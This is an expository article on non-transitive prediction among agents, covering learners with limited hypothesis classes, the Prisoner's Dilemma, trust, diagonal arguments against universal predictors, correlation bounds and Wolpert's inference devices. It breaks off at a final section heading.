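# Non-Transitive Prediction Among Agents and Its Consequences for Cooperation

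## What it means for one agent to predict another

Prediction is non-transitive when agent A can predict agent B, and B can predict agent C, but A cannot predict C. The agents may be people, firms, computer programs or learning algorithms. This matters mainly for cooperation, because an agent deciding whether to cooperate often has to forecast what the others will do. Researchers in game theory, machine learning, logic and trust each study part of the subject, usually without naming it.

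A constructed example shows that very simple agents can get into this situation. A, B and C each choose left (L) or right (R) in every round, and each sees what the others chose. A looks for patterns that repeat every one or two rounds. There are four: always L, always R, LRLR… and RLRL…. B also looks for patterns that repeat every three rounds, which adds six (LLR, LRL, LRR, and the same three with L and R swapped), for a total of ten. B's own choices alternate, starting with L, and C repeats L, L, R. An observer drops a pattern as soon as it sees a choice that does not fit it.

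| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's choice | L | R | L | R | L | R |
| Patterns A has left for B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C's choice | L | L | R | L | L | R |
| Patterns B has left for C | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patterns A has left for C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After two rounds, A has ruled out every pattern for B except the correct one, so it predicts B without error from round three on. B needs three rounds to identify C's pattern and predicts C without error from round four on. A never learns to predict C, because no pattern that repeats every one or two rounds fits L, L, R. By round three, C's choices have ruled out all four of A's patterns. If A falls back on its most accurate pattern, always L, it is still wrong every third round.

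### The predictive relation

The notation A → B means that A can come to forecast B's behaviour correctly, even if it makes mistakes at first. In the example, A → B and B → C hold, but A → C does not. If B acts at random, a correct forecast gives the right odds, not necessarily the right outcome. An agent that knows B tosses a fair coin each round therefore predicts B, although it would guess the wrong side half the time. A → B does not imply that B can predict A.

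An agent can acquire this ability by learning from behaviour, as A and B do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual vocabulary for agents that learn in each other's company. A history is the record of what an agent has done and perceived so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, after any history. "Alternate" and "copy whatever the other agent did last" are both policies. The hypothesis class is the set of policies that a learner considers possible for another agent. A's class has four members and B's has ten. The prior assigns each policy in the class a positive probability before the learner has seen anything, and these probabilities add up to one.

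After each observation a Bayesian learner revises these probabilities by a fixed rule:

new probability of a policy = old probability × (chance the policy gave to the observed action) ÷ (chance the learner's whole mixture of policies gave to it)

Suppose B starts by giving each of its ten patterns a probability of 1/10. C's opening L rules out five of them and raises the other five to 1/5. Two of those five, always L and LLR, continue with L, so B puts the chance of another L at 2/5. When C plays L again, both patterns rise to 1/2, and B considers L and R equally likely in round three. C then plays R, which raises LLR to 1. Because the rule only multiplies probabilities, a policy that starts at zero stays there. A's prior gives C's policy a probability of zero. Game theorists say that such a prior lacks a grain of truth, because it doesn't give positive probability to what the other agents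 actually do.

An agent can also predict another by reading its program, without watching it act. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) built agents that read each other's source code before playing a one-round game and cooperate based on what they can prove about that code. A simpler method is to run the other program, which works only if the program halts.

The strictest form of prediction requires a set-up that guarantees the right answer. David Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) defines inference devices in this way. The definition does not restrict how a device and its object interact physically at any given moment, so it covers instruments that observe as well as those that forecast.

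Because of these differences, a theorem about one kind of arrow needs a separate argument before it applies to another. For example, a learner can be wrong for a thousand rounds and still end up with A → B, so a proof that relies on guaranteed prediction, which allows no errors, may not hold for learners.

### Chains and overlapping groups

A relation such as → is reflexive if A → A for every A, and symmetric if A → B always implies B → A. It is transitive if A → B and B → C together always imply A → C. For example, "older than" is transitive but not symmetric, and the reverse is true of "lives within a mile of". A single exception is enough to make a relation non-transitive.

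If we add to the example that A always chooses L and that C looks for the same ten patterns as B, then each agent's behaviour lies within its own hypothesis class. Each agent can therefore predict itself, so the relation is reflexive. It is not symmetric, because C → A holds but A → C does not. All other arrows between different agents hold.

Grouping the agents by hypothesis class puts B and C together and A alone. Having the same class is an equivalence relation, meaning that it is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Equivalence relations always split agents into separate groups, because if two groups shared a member, transitivity through that member would merge them.

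If A and B can predict each other, and B and C can predict each other, but A and C cannot, mutual prediction is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive, which makes it a tolerance relation. The groups whose members can all predict each other are {A, B} and {B, C}, which overlap at the intermediary, B. Knowing only that B has mutual prediction with both neighbours is not enough to tell whether those neighbours can predict each other.

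Tolerance relations are common in perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells a case, derived from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a medical device that passes electric current through a patient's body. Nobody can feel the difference between adjacent settings. The patient earns a thousand dollars for each daily step up, but after ten years is in such pain that a rational person would give up everything to return to the first setting.

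Transitivity can also need proof even when it seems obvious. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) studies when one agent can imitate another well enough to pass for it. The paper finds two gaps in the argument that if A can imitate everything B does, and B can imitate C, then A can imitate C. First, A reproduces B's abilities only when B is the one prompting it. Second, whether an imitation succeeds depends on which agent asks the questions. Imitation and prediction are different abilities, but the intuitive argument that prediction is transitive has the same form.

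Prediction is transitive in some settings. *Collaborative Behavior Models for Optimized Human-Robot Teamwork* (2019) models agents that plan their movements around one another. Each agent predicts how the others would respond if they knew its intended path, although the paper acknowledges that they generally do not know it. At the point the paper calls the collaborative equilibrium, every agent predicts every other agent's response correctly, and the paper describes the predictions there as reflexive and transitive. The model does not guarantee this away from that equilibrium.

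### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the other player's reply

The standard test case for cooperation is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. In the usual version, two prisoners each choose whether to confess or stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also includes a version in which Bill has a blue cap and prefers red, while Rose has a red cap and prefers blue. Each chooses whether to hand over their cap or keep it, and each would most like to have both caps.

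Suppose each player values their own cap at 0.5 and the other player's cap at 1.5. If we measure gains and losses relative to both players keeping their caps, the payoffs are the same as those used for the game in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020). Bill's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Rose cooperates (gives) | Rose defects (keeps) |
|---|---|---|
| Bill cooperates (gives) | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
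| Bill defects (keeps) | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Whatever Rose does, Bill is 0.5 better off keeping his cap, and the same holds for Rose. So both keep their caps and end with 0, when each could have had 1. The same dilemma arises with any payoffs that rank in this order, from highest to lowest: defecting alone, joint cooperation, joint defection, cooperating alone.

Bill's choice can change if he predicts how Rose's move depends on his. If he predicts only which move she will make, he does better by keeping, whichever move he expects. Suppose Rose sees what Bill has done before she decides, and does the same with probability q. Bill then earns 1.5q − 0.5 on average by giving and 1.5 − 1.5q by keeping, so giving is better when q exceeds two-thirds. The philosopher Peter Danielson favours a rule with the same logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls reciprocal cooperation. An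 agent following this rule cooperates if the other player would cooperate in return but would defect if the agent defected, and it defects in all other cases.

When the same players meet repeatedly, each can respond to the other's move in a later round. The strategy tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation earns 10 and constant defection earns 1.5. Against a player who cooperates unconditionally, constant cooperation also earns 10, but constant defection earns 15. Whether cooperation or defection earns more therefore depends on the other player's policy, but an agent can't identify that policy from a history of mutual cooperation, because both policies produce the same behaviour until someone defects. According to Dafoe and colleagues, the general difficulty is that strategies are unobservable, most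 games have far too many of them to search, and players may have reason to misrepresent their own. An agent can correctly predict everything that happens and still be wrong about how the other player would respond to a defection, which is what determines whether cooperating is worthwhile in this game.

In other games, such as the stag hunt, an agent only needs a forecast of its partner's move to choose well. Two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each, a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing, and a hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Hunting stag therefore has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the partner also hunts stag is above three-quarters.

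### Predicting, trusting and cooperating

Predicting an agent, trusting it and cooperating with it are different things, though they are easily confused. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, criticised research on organisations for confusing them. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that this party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. Predictability does not produce that willingness by itself. An employee may know for certain that a manager punishes whoever brings bad news, and withhold bad news for that reason.

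People can rely on a prediction without trusting anyone. *The Metaphysics of Trust* discusses the philosopher Annette Baier's example of the citizens of Königsberg, who allegedly set their clocks by Immanuel Kant's daily walk. They relied on Kant's regularity but did not trust him to keep time for them, and on Baier's view a change in his habits could have disappointed them without betraying them.

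People can also trust someone who they think may let them down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes parents who leave teenagers in charge of the house, believing that they may well abuse the trust but hoping to make them more responsible. The entry treats this case as unusual, but holds that trust in general involves risk and that a guarantee would remove the need for it. Some philosophers disagree and say that to trust someone is to judge that relying on them carries little risk, which brings trust close to prediction. Their critics answer that this leaves no difference between trusting a person and merely relying on one. Trust also usually concerns a particular task, so that A trusts B to do X, whereas the prediction relation A → B concerns B's behaviour as a whole.

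Cooperation does not require trust. In an example from Mayer and colleagues, an employee works with an untrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. The employee only needs to predict how the colleague will behave under that threat. Even prediction is not always necessary, since a player who cooperates unconditionally does not need to predict what anyone will do.

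Better foresight can prevent cooperation, as Dafoe and colleagues illustrate with the Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. In the last round nobody has a reason to cooperate, because no later round can reward it. Players who foresee this have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. It applies all the way back only if the players know the length of the game, know that the others know it, and so on through at least as many levels as there are rounds. With fewer levels, the reasoning stops before the first round and cooperation remains possible.

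## Why the ability to predict does not pass along a chain

A may be unable to predict C even if A can predict B and B can predict C. A simple argument suggests otherwise. To predict C, B must have some model of C, and A's model of B should include it. A could then predict C by working out what B expects C to do. People often reason like this, for instance when they guess how a judge will rule from how the judge's former clerk prepares a case.

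The argument needs five assumptions:

- A models B's forecasts and not only B's actions.
- A sees the evidence that B uses.
- A can afford to run B's model of C.
- The errors in A's model of B and in B's model of C stay small.
- C does not react to A's forecast in a way that makes it wrong.

Any one of these can fail even if A predicts B's actions perfectly.

### How each assumption can fail

Suppose B has soup for lunch every day and also knows exactly what C will order. A soon predicts B's lunch without error but learns nothing about C from it. Prediction fails to pass along the chain in the example of repeating patterns for the same reason, since B's forecasts never affect B's choices. If B had to fetch C's lunch before C arrived, B's actions would reveal its forecasts, and A could learn from them.

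Now suppose C takes an umbrella whenever the barometer in the hall has fallen overnight, which happens at random on half of all nights. B checks the barometer each morning. A knows how B makes its forecasts but cannot see the barometer, so A can do no better than forecast 50% every day. Statisticians would still call A's forecasts calibrated, meaning that among the days on which a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance, the event happens on 30%, and likewise for every other figure. A stricter version requires this to hold within any set of days that a computable rule could pick out in advance from the available information. *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985) proves that any two sequences of forecasts calibrated in this stricter sense must agree in the long run, but also that the correct forecasts depend on the information available. A and B are therefore both calibrated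 on what they know, even though only B can tell whether C will take the umbrella today.

A may lack the computing time to predict C even when it has all the information. If C plays whatever move a chess program picks after searching for an hour, B can predict C by running the same program on an equally fast computer. A may know every line of the program and still be unable to predict the move if it has only a minute.

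Errors can also build up. If A is right about B's expectations on four days out of five, and B is right about C on four days out of five, A may be wrong about C on two days out of five.

Finally, C may react to A's prediction. Suppose C is a striker who finds out which way the goalkeeper, A, expects a penalty to go, and shoots the other way. B is a spectator who sits in the same seat at every match, so A can predict B. B also knows what the goalkeeper expects, so B can predict the shot. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) uses the term "counterpredictive device" for anything designed to act against any prediction of its behaviour that it learns about. Such a device needs neither free will nor chance, and an onlooker can predict it perfectly if the device never learns the forecast. More information or a faster computer would not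 help the goalkeeper, because C shoots the other way whatever the goalkeeper concludes.

### A player that defeats a given forecaster

C does not need to be told A's forecast if C can calculate it, so one can build a non-transitive chain around almost any forecaster.

Let A be a forecaster that computes, after any history of an agent's choices, the probability that the agent will choose L next. Assume that A always finishes this computation, that it states its probabilities as exact fractions, and that its probability for L approaches 1 if an agent always chooses L. Agent B always chooses L. Agent C runs a copy of A on the record of C's own choices, then chooses R if A gives L a probability above one half, and L otherwise. B forecasts C by running A on C's record and applying the same rule.

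A can predict B by assumption. B can predict C from the first round, because B and C do the same calculation. But however long A watches, it never gives C's next choice a probability above one half. A forecaster that had learned C's fixed rule would become certain of that choice, so A cannot predict C.

For example, suppose A estimates the chance of L as (number of Ls so far + 1) ÷ (number of rounds so far + 2).

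| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's probability that B chooses L | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 5/6 | 6/7 |
| B's choice | L | L | L | L | L | L |
| A's probability that C chooses L | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| C's choice | L | R | L | R | L | R |

A's estimate for B climbs towards 1. Its estimate for C starts at one half, so C chooses L. That pushes the estimate above one half, so C chooses R, which brings it back. C therefore alternates between L and R. A forecaster that looked for alternation would predict this C easily, but a player that ran the new forecaster and chose the opposite of each prediction would make it fail too.

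### Where the argument comes from

Logicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses a method that supposedly handles every case to build a case that the method gets wrong. The philosopher Hilary Putnam applied one to prediction in 1963 to challenge Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which sought a formula for how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* explains the two conditions Putnam set for such a formula. Given enough instances of any pattern that a computer could generate, the formula should give the next instance a probability above one half and keep it there. It should also be possible to compute how many further instances this takes. Putnam proved that no formula can meet both conditions. Later versions replace the second condition with the simpler one that the formula be computable,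 and their proof constructs a sequence the same way C makes its choices. Adding B extends this result from one forecaster and one sequence to a chain of three agents.

Carnap replied that a formula only needs to handle laws in which each event depends on a fixed number of preceding events. One of Putnam's examples was a sequence in which red occupies the prime-numbered positions, and Carnap said that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. A player that defeats A can be very ordinary, however, which weakens the similar objection that A is unlikely to meet a player designed to defeat it. In the table above, each of C's choices depends only on the one before. More generally, Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that for every computable predictor there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every step, and that the shortest program that generates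 this sequence is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest program for the predictor. A rival with a copy of A therefore needs very little additional code to defeat it.

Legg showed that, for any n, some predictor can learn every sequence that a program of n bits or fewer can generate, but that any such predictor must itself be at least roughly n bits long. Increasing A's complexity could therefore let it predict a particular C, but there would still be a slightly more complex player that it couldn't predict.

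Randomising its guesses does not help A either, because C can estimate how likely A is to guess L and choose whichever action A is less likely to guess. Legg concluded that A then does no better than if it guessed completely at random. Randomising is more useful for calibration. *Asymptotic Calibration* treats forecasting as a game against nature, in which a forecaster who is not allowed to randomise loses to some sequence of data. But a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing what C will do next, as A was with the umbrella.

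Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, reached a similar result in statistics by imagining weather that depends on the forecast. For example, if the forecaster gives rain a 30% chance, the true chance is 80%. Whatever figure the forecaster states, the true chance is different, so no forecaster can be calibrated under every possible kind of weather. In a comment published with Oakes's article, Dawid pointed out that every statistical forecasting system has sequences for which it is not calibrated. Legg cites this comment as an earlier statement of the impossibility for probabilistic forecasts.

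The construction works only if A is computable, because otherwise B and C could not run A. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short version of the proof for probabilities and describes a forecaster to which it does not apply. This forecaster, proposed by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, predicts with a weighted mixture of all computable probability models. The mixture learns every computable sequence, including C's, but no program can compute it.

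A must also always produce an answer. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* describes a program that sometimes searches forever without making a prediction. On any computable sequence this happens only finitely often, and the program's error rate falls to zero. A player that ran this program and did the opposite of each prediction would eventually wait forever for an answer. If the program always answered, the player's choices would form a computable sequence that the program got wrong every time, so its error rate could not fall to zero. Belot also proves that even a program of this sort cannot meet the stricter standard of eventually making no more mistakes on every computable sequence.

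### When B announces its forecast

B knows what C will do, so an obvious remedy is for B to state its forecast before C moves and for A to adopt it. Whether this works depends on what C opposes.

The remedy works if C runs a fixed copy of the original A. C keeps doing the opposite of what that copy predicts, but A no longer predicts the same way. In the table's example, B announces L, R, L, R and so on, and A is right every round once it starts listening to B, so A → C now holds.

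If C reacts to whatever A actually forecasts, as the striker does, B cannot give A a correct forecast by announcing one. If B announces L, A expects L and C chooses R. If B announces R, A expects R and C chooses L. B knows what C will do in either case and could write it down in a sealed envelope, but any forecast it shares with A will be wrong.

Putnam thought that science escapes the diagonal argument because it accepts outside suggestions. In his view, scientists use the first proposed hypothesis that fits all the data so far, and they settle on the true one if anyone ever proposes it. B's announcements are such suggestions. Sterkenburg objects that any specific version of this method is as vulnerable as the formulas Putnam attacked. The same applies to A once it listens to B, because a new C could run both A and B and do the opposite of what A predicts. But then B could no longer forecast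 C by simulation. B would have to run C, which would run A, which would wait for B's forecast, and the calculation would never end.

A also needs a reason to believe B, and mathematics cannot always provide one. Legg proved that when n exceeds a threshold that depends on the formal system, no proof in that system can show that a predictor is able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n, even though such predictors exist. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of the system. Above the threshold, A has to rely on B's track record.

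People also react to public forecasts of prices and elections, and economists have asked whether such forecasts can be right. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) summarises the classic answer, which Grunberg and Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon gave in 1954. A correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within limits and changes continuously with the forecast. Suppose that when the forecast price is P, farmers plant an amount that makes the actual price 12 − P/2. A forecast of 10 then produces a price of 7, but a forecast of 8 is correct because it produces a price of 8.

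C's rule has no such solution because C's response changes abruptly at 50%. C always chooses L if A gives L a probability of 50% or less, and never does if A gives it a higher one, so no probability A gives can be correct. If C instead reacted gradually, choosing L with a probability of 20% when A said 80%, 40% when A said 60%, and so on, a forecast of 50% would be correct. A would then have the right probability for C's choice but still couldn't guess the choice better than chance.

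A correct public forecast can exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera notes that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know exactly how people react to the forecast, including how far they believe it. Palacio-Vera's own model contains a large population of "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not. For example, a forecast of a bank run can cause one if people believe it. With a significant share of hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. Hermits are less of a problem than C because the forecast is about what share of the population will act in a certain way, and that share can settle at an intermediate value.

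### How errors build up

Suppose that C doesn't react and that A does model B's forecasts, but A predicts B's yes-or-no forecasts correctly only 80% of the time, and B predicts C correctly only 80% of the time. A uses its guess about B's forecast as its own forecast of C. A is then right about C when both predictions are right, and also when both are wrong, because the two errors cancel when there are only two options.

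In the worst case the errors never coincide, so A is wrong 20% + 20% = 40% of the time and right 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, both links are right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both are wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so A is right 68% of the time. In both cases, A's accuracy falls further as the chain gets longer.

| Links, each right 80% of the time | Lowest possible accuracy | Accuracy if errors are independent |
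|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 60% | 68% |
| 3 | 40% | 60.8% |
| 4 | 20% | 56.5% |

If a chain has k independent links, each right with probability p, its accuracy is (1 + (2p − 1)^k) ÷ 2. This approaches one half as the chain grows, unless the links are perfect. If the links may not be independent, the chain's lowest possible accuracy depends on the sum of their error rates, so two links guarantee 95% accuracy only if their error rates total at most 5%.

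An accuracy of 68% can also be worthless. If C chooses L 70% of the time, A would do better to ignore B and always forecast L. None of these figures apply if A predicts only B's actions, because A can then be right about B every time and learn nothing about C.

### Correlation along a chain

When the quantities are amounts, such as how much each agent pays into a common fund, correlation is the usual measure of how well one predicts another. It runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the two amounts lie exactly on a rising straight line, and at 0 a straight-line forecast of one from the other is no better than always forecasting the average.

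Correlation is not transitive either. Suppose A and C pay in independent random amounts with the same spread, and B pays in the sum of the two. B's payments then have a correlation of about 0.71 with both A's and C's, but the correlation between A's and C's is zero. Two variables can even be negatively correlated when each is positively correlated with a third. A column carried by Good Morning America retells an example from a 2001 article about New York Yankees players with more than 300 at-bats in a season. Those with more triples tended to have more base hits, and those with more base hits tended to have more home runs, but those with more triples tended to have fewer home runs.

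Writing r for correlation, the lowest possible value for A and C is:

r(A,C) ≥ r(A,B) × r(B,C) − √(1 − r(A,B)²) × √(1 − r(B,C)²)

If two correlations are both 0.7, the third can be as low as 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02. *Correlation is Not (Always) Transitive* has a worked example with correlations of 0.68 and 0.70, in which the third is −0.05, about as low as the formula allows.

*When is correlation transitive* derives the limits from geometry. If each series of amounts is drawn as an arrow, the correlation between two series is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The angle between A and C can't exceed the angle from A to B plus the angle from B to C. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45.6 degrees. If A and B correlate at 0.7, and so do B and C, the angle between A and C can be just over 90 degrees, which makes their correlation slightly negative. When two correlations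 are positive, the third must be positive if the squares of the first two add up to more than 1. If one of them is 0.6, the other has to be above 0.8 to guarantee this.

Strong correlations do carry over fairly well. *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (Cook, 2019) shows that when two angles are small, the cosine of the third is close to the product of their cosines. Two correlations of 0.99 guarantee a third of at least 0.96, and two of 0.95 guarantee at least 0.80. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) works out which pairs of correlations guarantee a given level for the third, to connect variables measured in separate studies. For example, two equal correlations must each be at least 0.87 to guarantee a third correlation of at least 0.5.

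Predictive ability can weaken less along a chain of yes-or-no forecasts than along a chain of forecasts of amounts. If both options are equally common, being right 80% of the time corresponds to a correlation of 0.6. When two correlations are 0.6, the third can be as low as −0.28 for amounts, but no lower than 0.2 for yes-or-no forecasts. A correlation of 0.2 corresponds to the 60% accuracy in the table.

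### When prediction does pass along the chain

Prediction is transitive if A forecasts B's forecasts of C and not just B's actions, finishes before C acts, and does not change what C does. A eventually stops making mistakes about B's forecasts, and B eventually stops making mistakes about C. Once both have stopped, A's forecast of B's forecast always matches C's choice. If mistakes continue but C has only two options, A still does better than a coin toss as long as the two error rates add up to less than 50%.

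A can also learn to predict C without B's help if it has enough computing time. Legg describes a single short program that learns to predict every sequence that some other program can generate quickly enough, meaning that from some point on it takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to reach the nth symbol. At each round n, the predictor runs every program up to n bits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and picks one that fits the history. A could use this method to learn to predict any C that stays within the time limit, no matter who else can predict C. A player that runs this predictor in order to do the opposite of what it predicts can't stay within the limit.

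Prediction can also be transitive when the agents share a goal. In the model described earlier, robots and people plan their movements around one another, and all try to minimise a single joint cost. Fishman, Paxton and colleagues (2019), in *Collaborative Interaction Models for Optimized Human-Robot Teamwork*, assume that exactly one combination of movements has the lowest cost, and that the agents know the overall plan in advance or can communicate it clearly. That combination is the collaborative equilibrium, where A reaches the same forecast of C whether it predicts C directly or first predicts B and then works out how C would respond to B.

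A small example shows why this works at the equilibrium but can fail elsewhere. A, B and C want to stand close to one another, and C also wants to be close to a table. The joint cost is the sum of the squares of the three distances between them, plus the square of C's distance from the table. It is lowest when all three stand at the table. If A plans to stop 10 metres from the table, the cost is lowest with B at 8 metres and C at 6. But if B stands at 8 metres and A is free to move, the cost is lowest with C at 4.8 metres. The two forecasts of C's position differ by 1.2 metres. If A plans to go to the table, both forecasts put C at the table.

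The group can stay near the equilibrium even if the forecasts aren't exact. Fishman and colleagues show that a robot can treat its forecasting errors as disturbances, and that the group's movements remain stable as long as the robot can correct for disturbances of that size. The model doesn't cover situations with several equally good outcomes. If two tables suit C equally well, A could expect everyone to meet at one while C heads for the other.

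## Inference devices: a formal model in which prediction is not transitive

In most of the cases so far, A fails to predict C because A lacks evidence or computing time, or because C works against A. David Wolpert's theory of inference devices puts no limit on what a device can observe or compute, and no device in it has a motive to defeat another. Even so, A can predict B and B can predict C without A being able to predict C. Wolpert also found a condition under which prediction is transitive, but the condition has a drawback.

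### Worlds, setups and conclusions

*Physical limits of inference* starts from a set of possible worlds. Each world is a complete history of the universe, past and future, that the laws of physics allow. The paper represents anything that can differ between worlds, such as whether it rains in London tomorrow, as a function that gives a value for each world.

An inference device is a pair of such functions. The setup function gives the device's configuration in each world, including the question it must answer. The conclusion function gives its answer, which is +1 for yes and −1 for no, and each answer must occur in at least one world. For a weather forecaster, the setup might consist of the question "Will it rain tomorrow?", today's readings and a computer program, and the conclusion is the forecaster's yes or no. The definition does not involve time, so it also covers records of the past,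 such as a diary and its reader.

A probe is a question about whether a quantity has one particular value. A yes-or-no quantity has two probes, "Is it yes?" and "Is it no?" A device weakly infers a quantity if, for every probe, it has a setup under which its answer is right in every world where it has that setup. Device A infers device B, written A → B, if A infers B's conclusion. A therefore infers B if A has one setup under which its answer always matches B's and another under which its answer is always the opposite.

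Wolpert points out that many of the theory's impossibility results depend on requiring both setups. The requirement may seem harmless, since anyone who knows whether a shop is open can answer both "Is it open?" and "Is it closed?" One of the impossibility results is that no device can infer itself, because both yes and no are wrong answers to the question "Will your answer be no?" The relation is therefore never reflexive, so it cannot be an equivalence relation or a tolerance relation.

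Every device thus has at least one quantity that it cannot infer but some other device can. Wolpert concludes that Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong, at least on one reading, to think that an intellect with complete knowledge of the present could predict the entire future. Adding a second intellect would not help, because the two together would count as one device.

### Why two independent devices cannot infer each other

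Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Wolpert's Theorem 1 states that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other.

*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) illustrates the theorem with two people. Suppose we ask Bob whether Alice will answer yes, and ask Alice whether Bob will answer no. Alice is wrong if their answers match and Bob is wrong if they differ, so they can't both be right, however intelligent they are or however much computing power they have.

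The general proof has the same form. If the two devices infer each other, device 1 has a setup that makes their answers match, and device 2 has a setup that makes them differ. Because the devices are distinguishable, there is a world in which both have these setups, and their answers there would have to both match and differ, which is impossible.

One device can still infer another that cannot infer it. *Physical limits of inference* gives an example in which each cell of a grid holds a purple and a yellow particle, and each particle can spin up or down. The purple device's setup picks a row and its conclusion is the purple spin, while the yellow device's setup picks a column and its conclusion is the yellow spin. The purple device infers the yellow one if the two spins match in every cell of one row and are opposite in every cell of another. Every column crosses both rows, so it contains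 both a match and a mismatch, and the yellow device cannot infer the purple one.

Theorem 1 does not apply to devices that share a setup. If a single switch configures both, and their answers always match in one position and always differ in the other, each infers the other. The theorem also covers only predictions about conclusions. Two people can each be certain what the other will have for lunch, provided that neither person's order depends on their own answer.

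### A chain of eight worlds

Wolpert states in a single sentence that inference among devices is in general non-transitive. A small constructed example shows how this can happen. Let s1, s2 and y3 each be +1 or −1 in any combination, which gives eight worlds. Devices 1, 2 and 3 take the parts of A, B and C:

- Device 1 has setup s1 and concludes s1 × s2 × y3.
- Device 2 has setup s2 and concludes s2 × y3.
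- Device 3 concludes y3. Its setup makes no difference here, so we can let it equal y3 as well.

| World | s1 | s2 | Device 3 concludes | Device 2 concludes | Device 1 concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 5 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 6 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
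| 8 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Device 2 infers device 3, because their answers always match when s2 is +1 and always differ when s2 is −1. Device 1 infers device 2 in the same way, using s1. But device 1 does not infer device 3. When s1 is +1, their answers match in worlds 1 and 2 but differ in worlds 3 and 4. When s1 is −1, they match in worlds 7 and 8 but differ in worlds 5 and 6. If all eight worlds are equally likely, device 1's answer gives no information about device 3's.

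Device 1 can be sure of device 2's answer without knowing which question device 2 is answering. Suppose B opens one of two envelopes, one containing the question "Will C come to dinner?" and the other "Will C stay away?" A may be certain that B will say yes and still not know whether C will come. In the soup example, A could predict only B's lunch. Here A can predict whether B's forecast about C will be yes or no, but not which question it answers.

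### A ring of three devices

The chain becomes a ring if device 3 can also infer device 1. One such ring gives device 3 its own setup, s3, and includes only the worlds in which s1 × s2 × s3 = 1. This leaves four combinations of setups, each with two possible values of y3. The devices' conclusions are defined as before. In these worlds s1 × s2 equals s3, so device 1's conclusion equals s3 × y3. Device 3's conclusion therefore matches device 1's when s3 is +1 and is the opposite when s3 is −1.

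| s1 | s2 | s3 | Answers of devices 1 and 2 | Answers of devices 2 and 3 | Answers of devices 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | Same | Same | Same |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | Same | Opposite | Opposite |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | Opposite | Same | Opposite |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | Opposite | Opposite | Same |

Each device infers the next one around the ring. Every pair of devices is distinguishable, because we can choose any two setups freely and let the remaining one adjust. Wolpert states in Proposition 3(i) that such rings exist. The example in the proof gives device 2 the same conclusion in every world, which the definition of a device does not allow. But the ring in the table satisfies the definition.

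The ring gives another proof that inference is not transitive. If it were, device 1 would infer device 3 by way of device 2. Device 3 also infers device 1, so two distinguishable devices would infer each other, which contradicts Theorem 1. The same argument applies to every device in the ring, so none can infer the device two steps ahead.

Part (ii) of the proposition rules out rings of any length when all the setups can be chosen jointly. Suppose we could set s1 and s2 to +1 and s3 to −1. Device 1's answer would match device 2's, and device 2's would match device 3's, but device 3's would be the opposite of device 1's, which is a contradiction. The condition s1 × s2 × s3 = 1 excludes exactly the combinations that lead to this contradiction. Something therefore has to coordinate the three setups, so agents who choose their questions independently cannot form such a ring. They can form an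 open chain, since the eight-world example contains every combination of setups.

### How control over the setup restores the link

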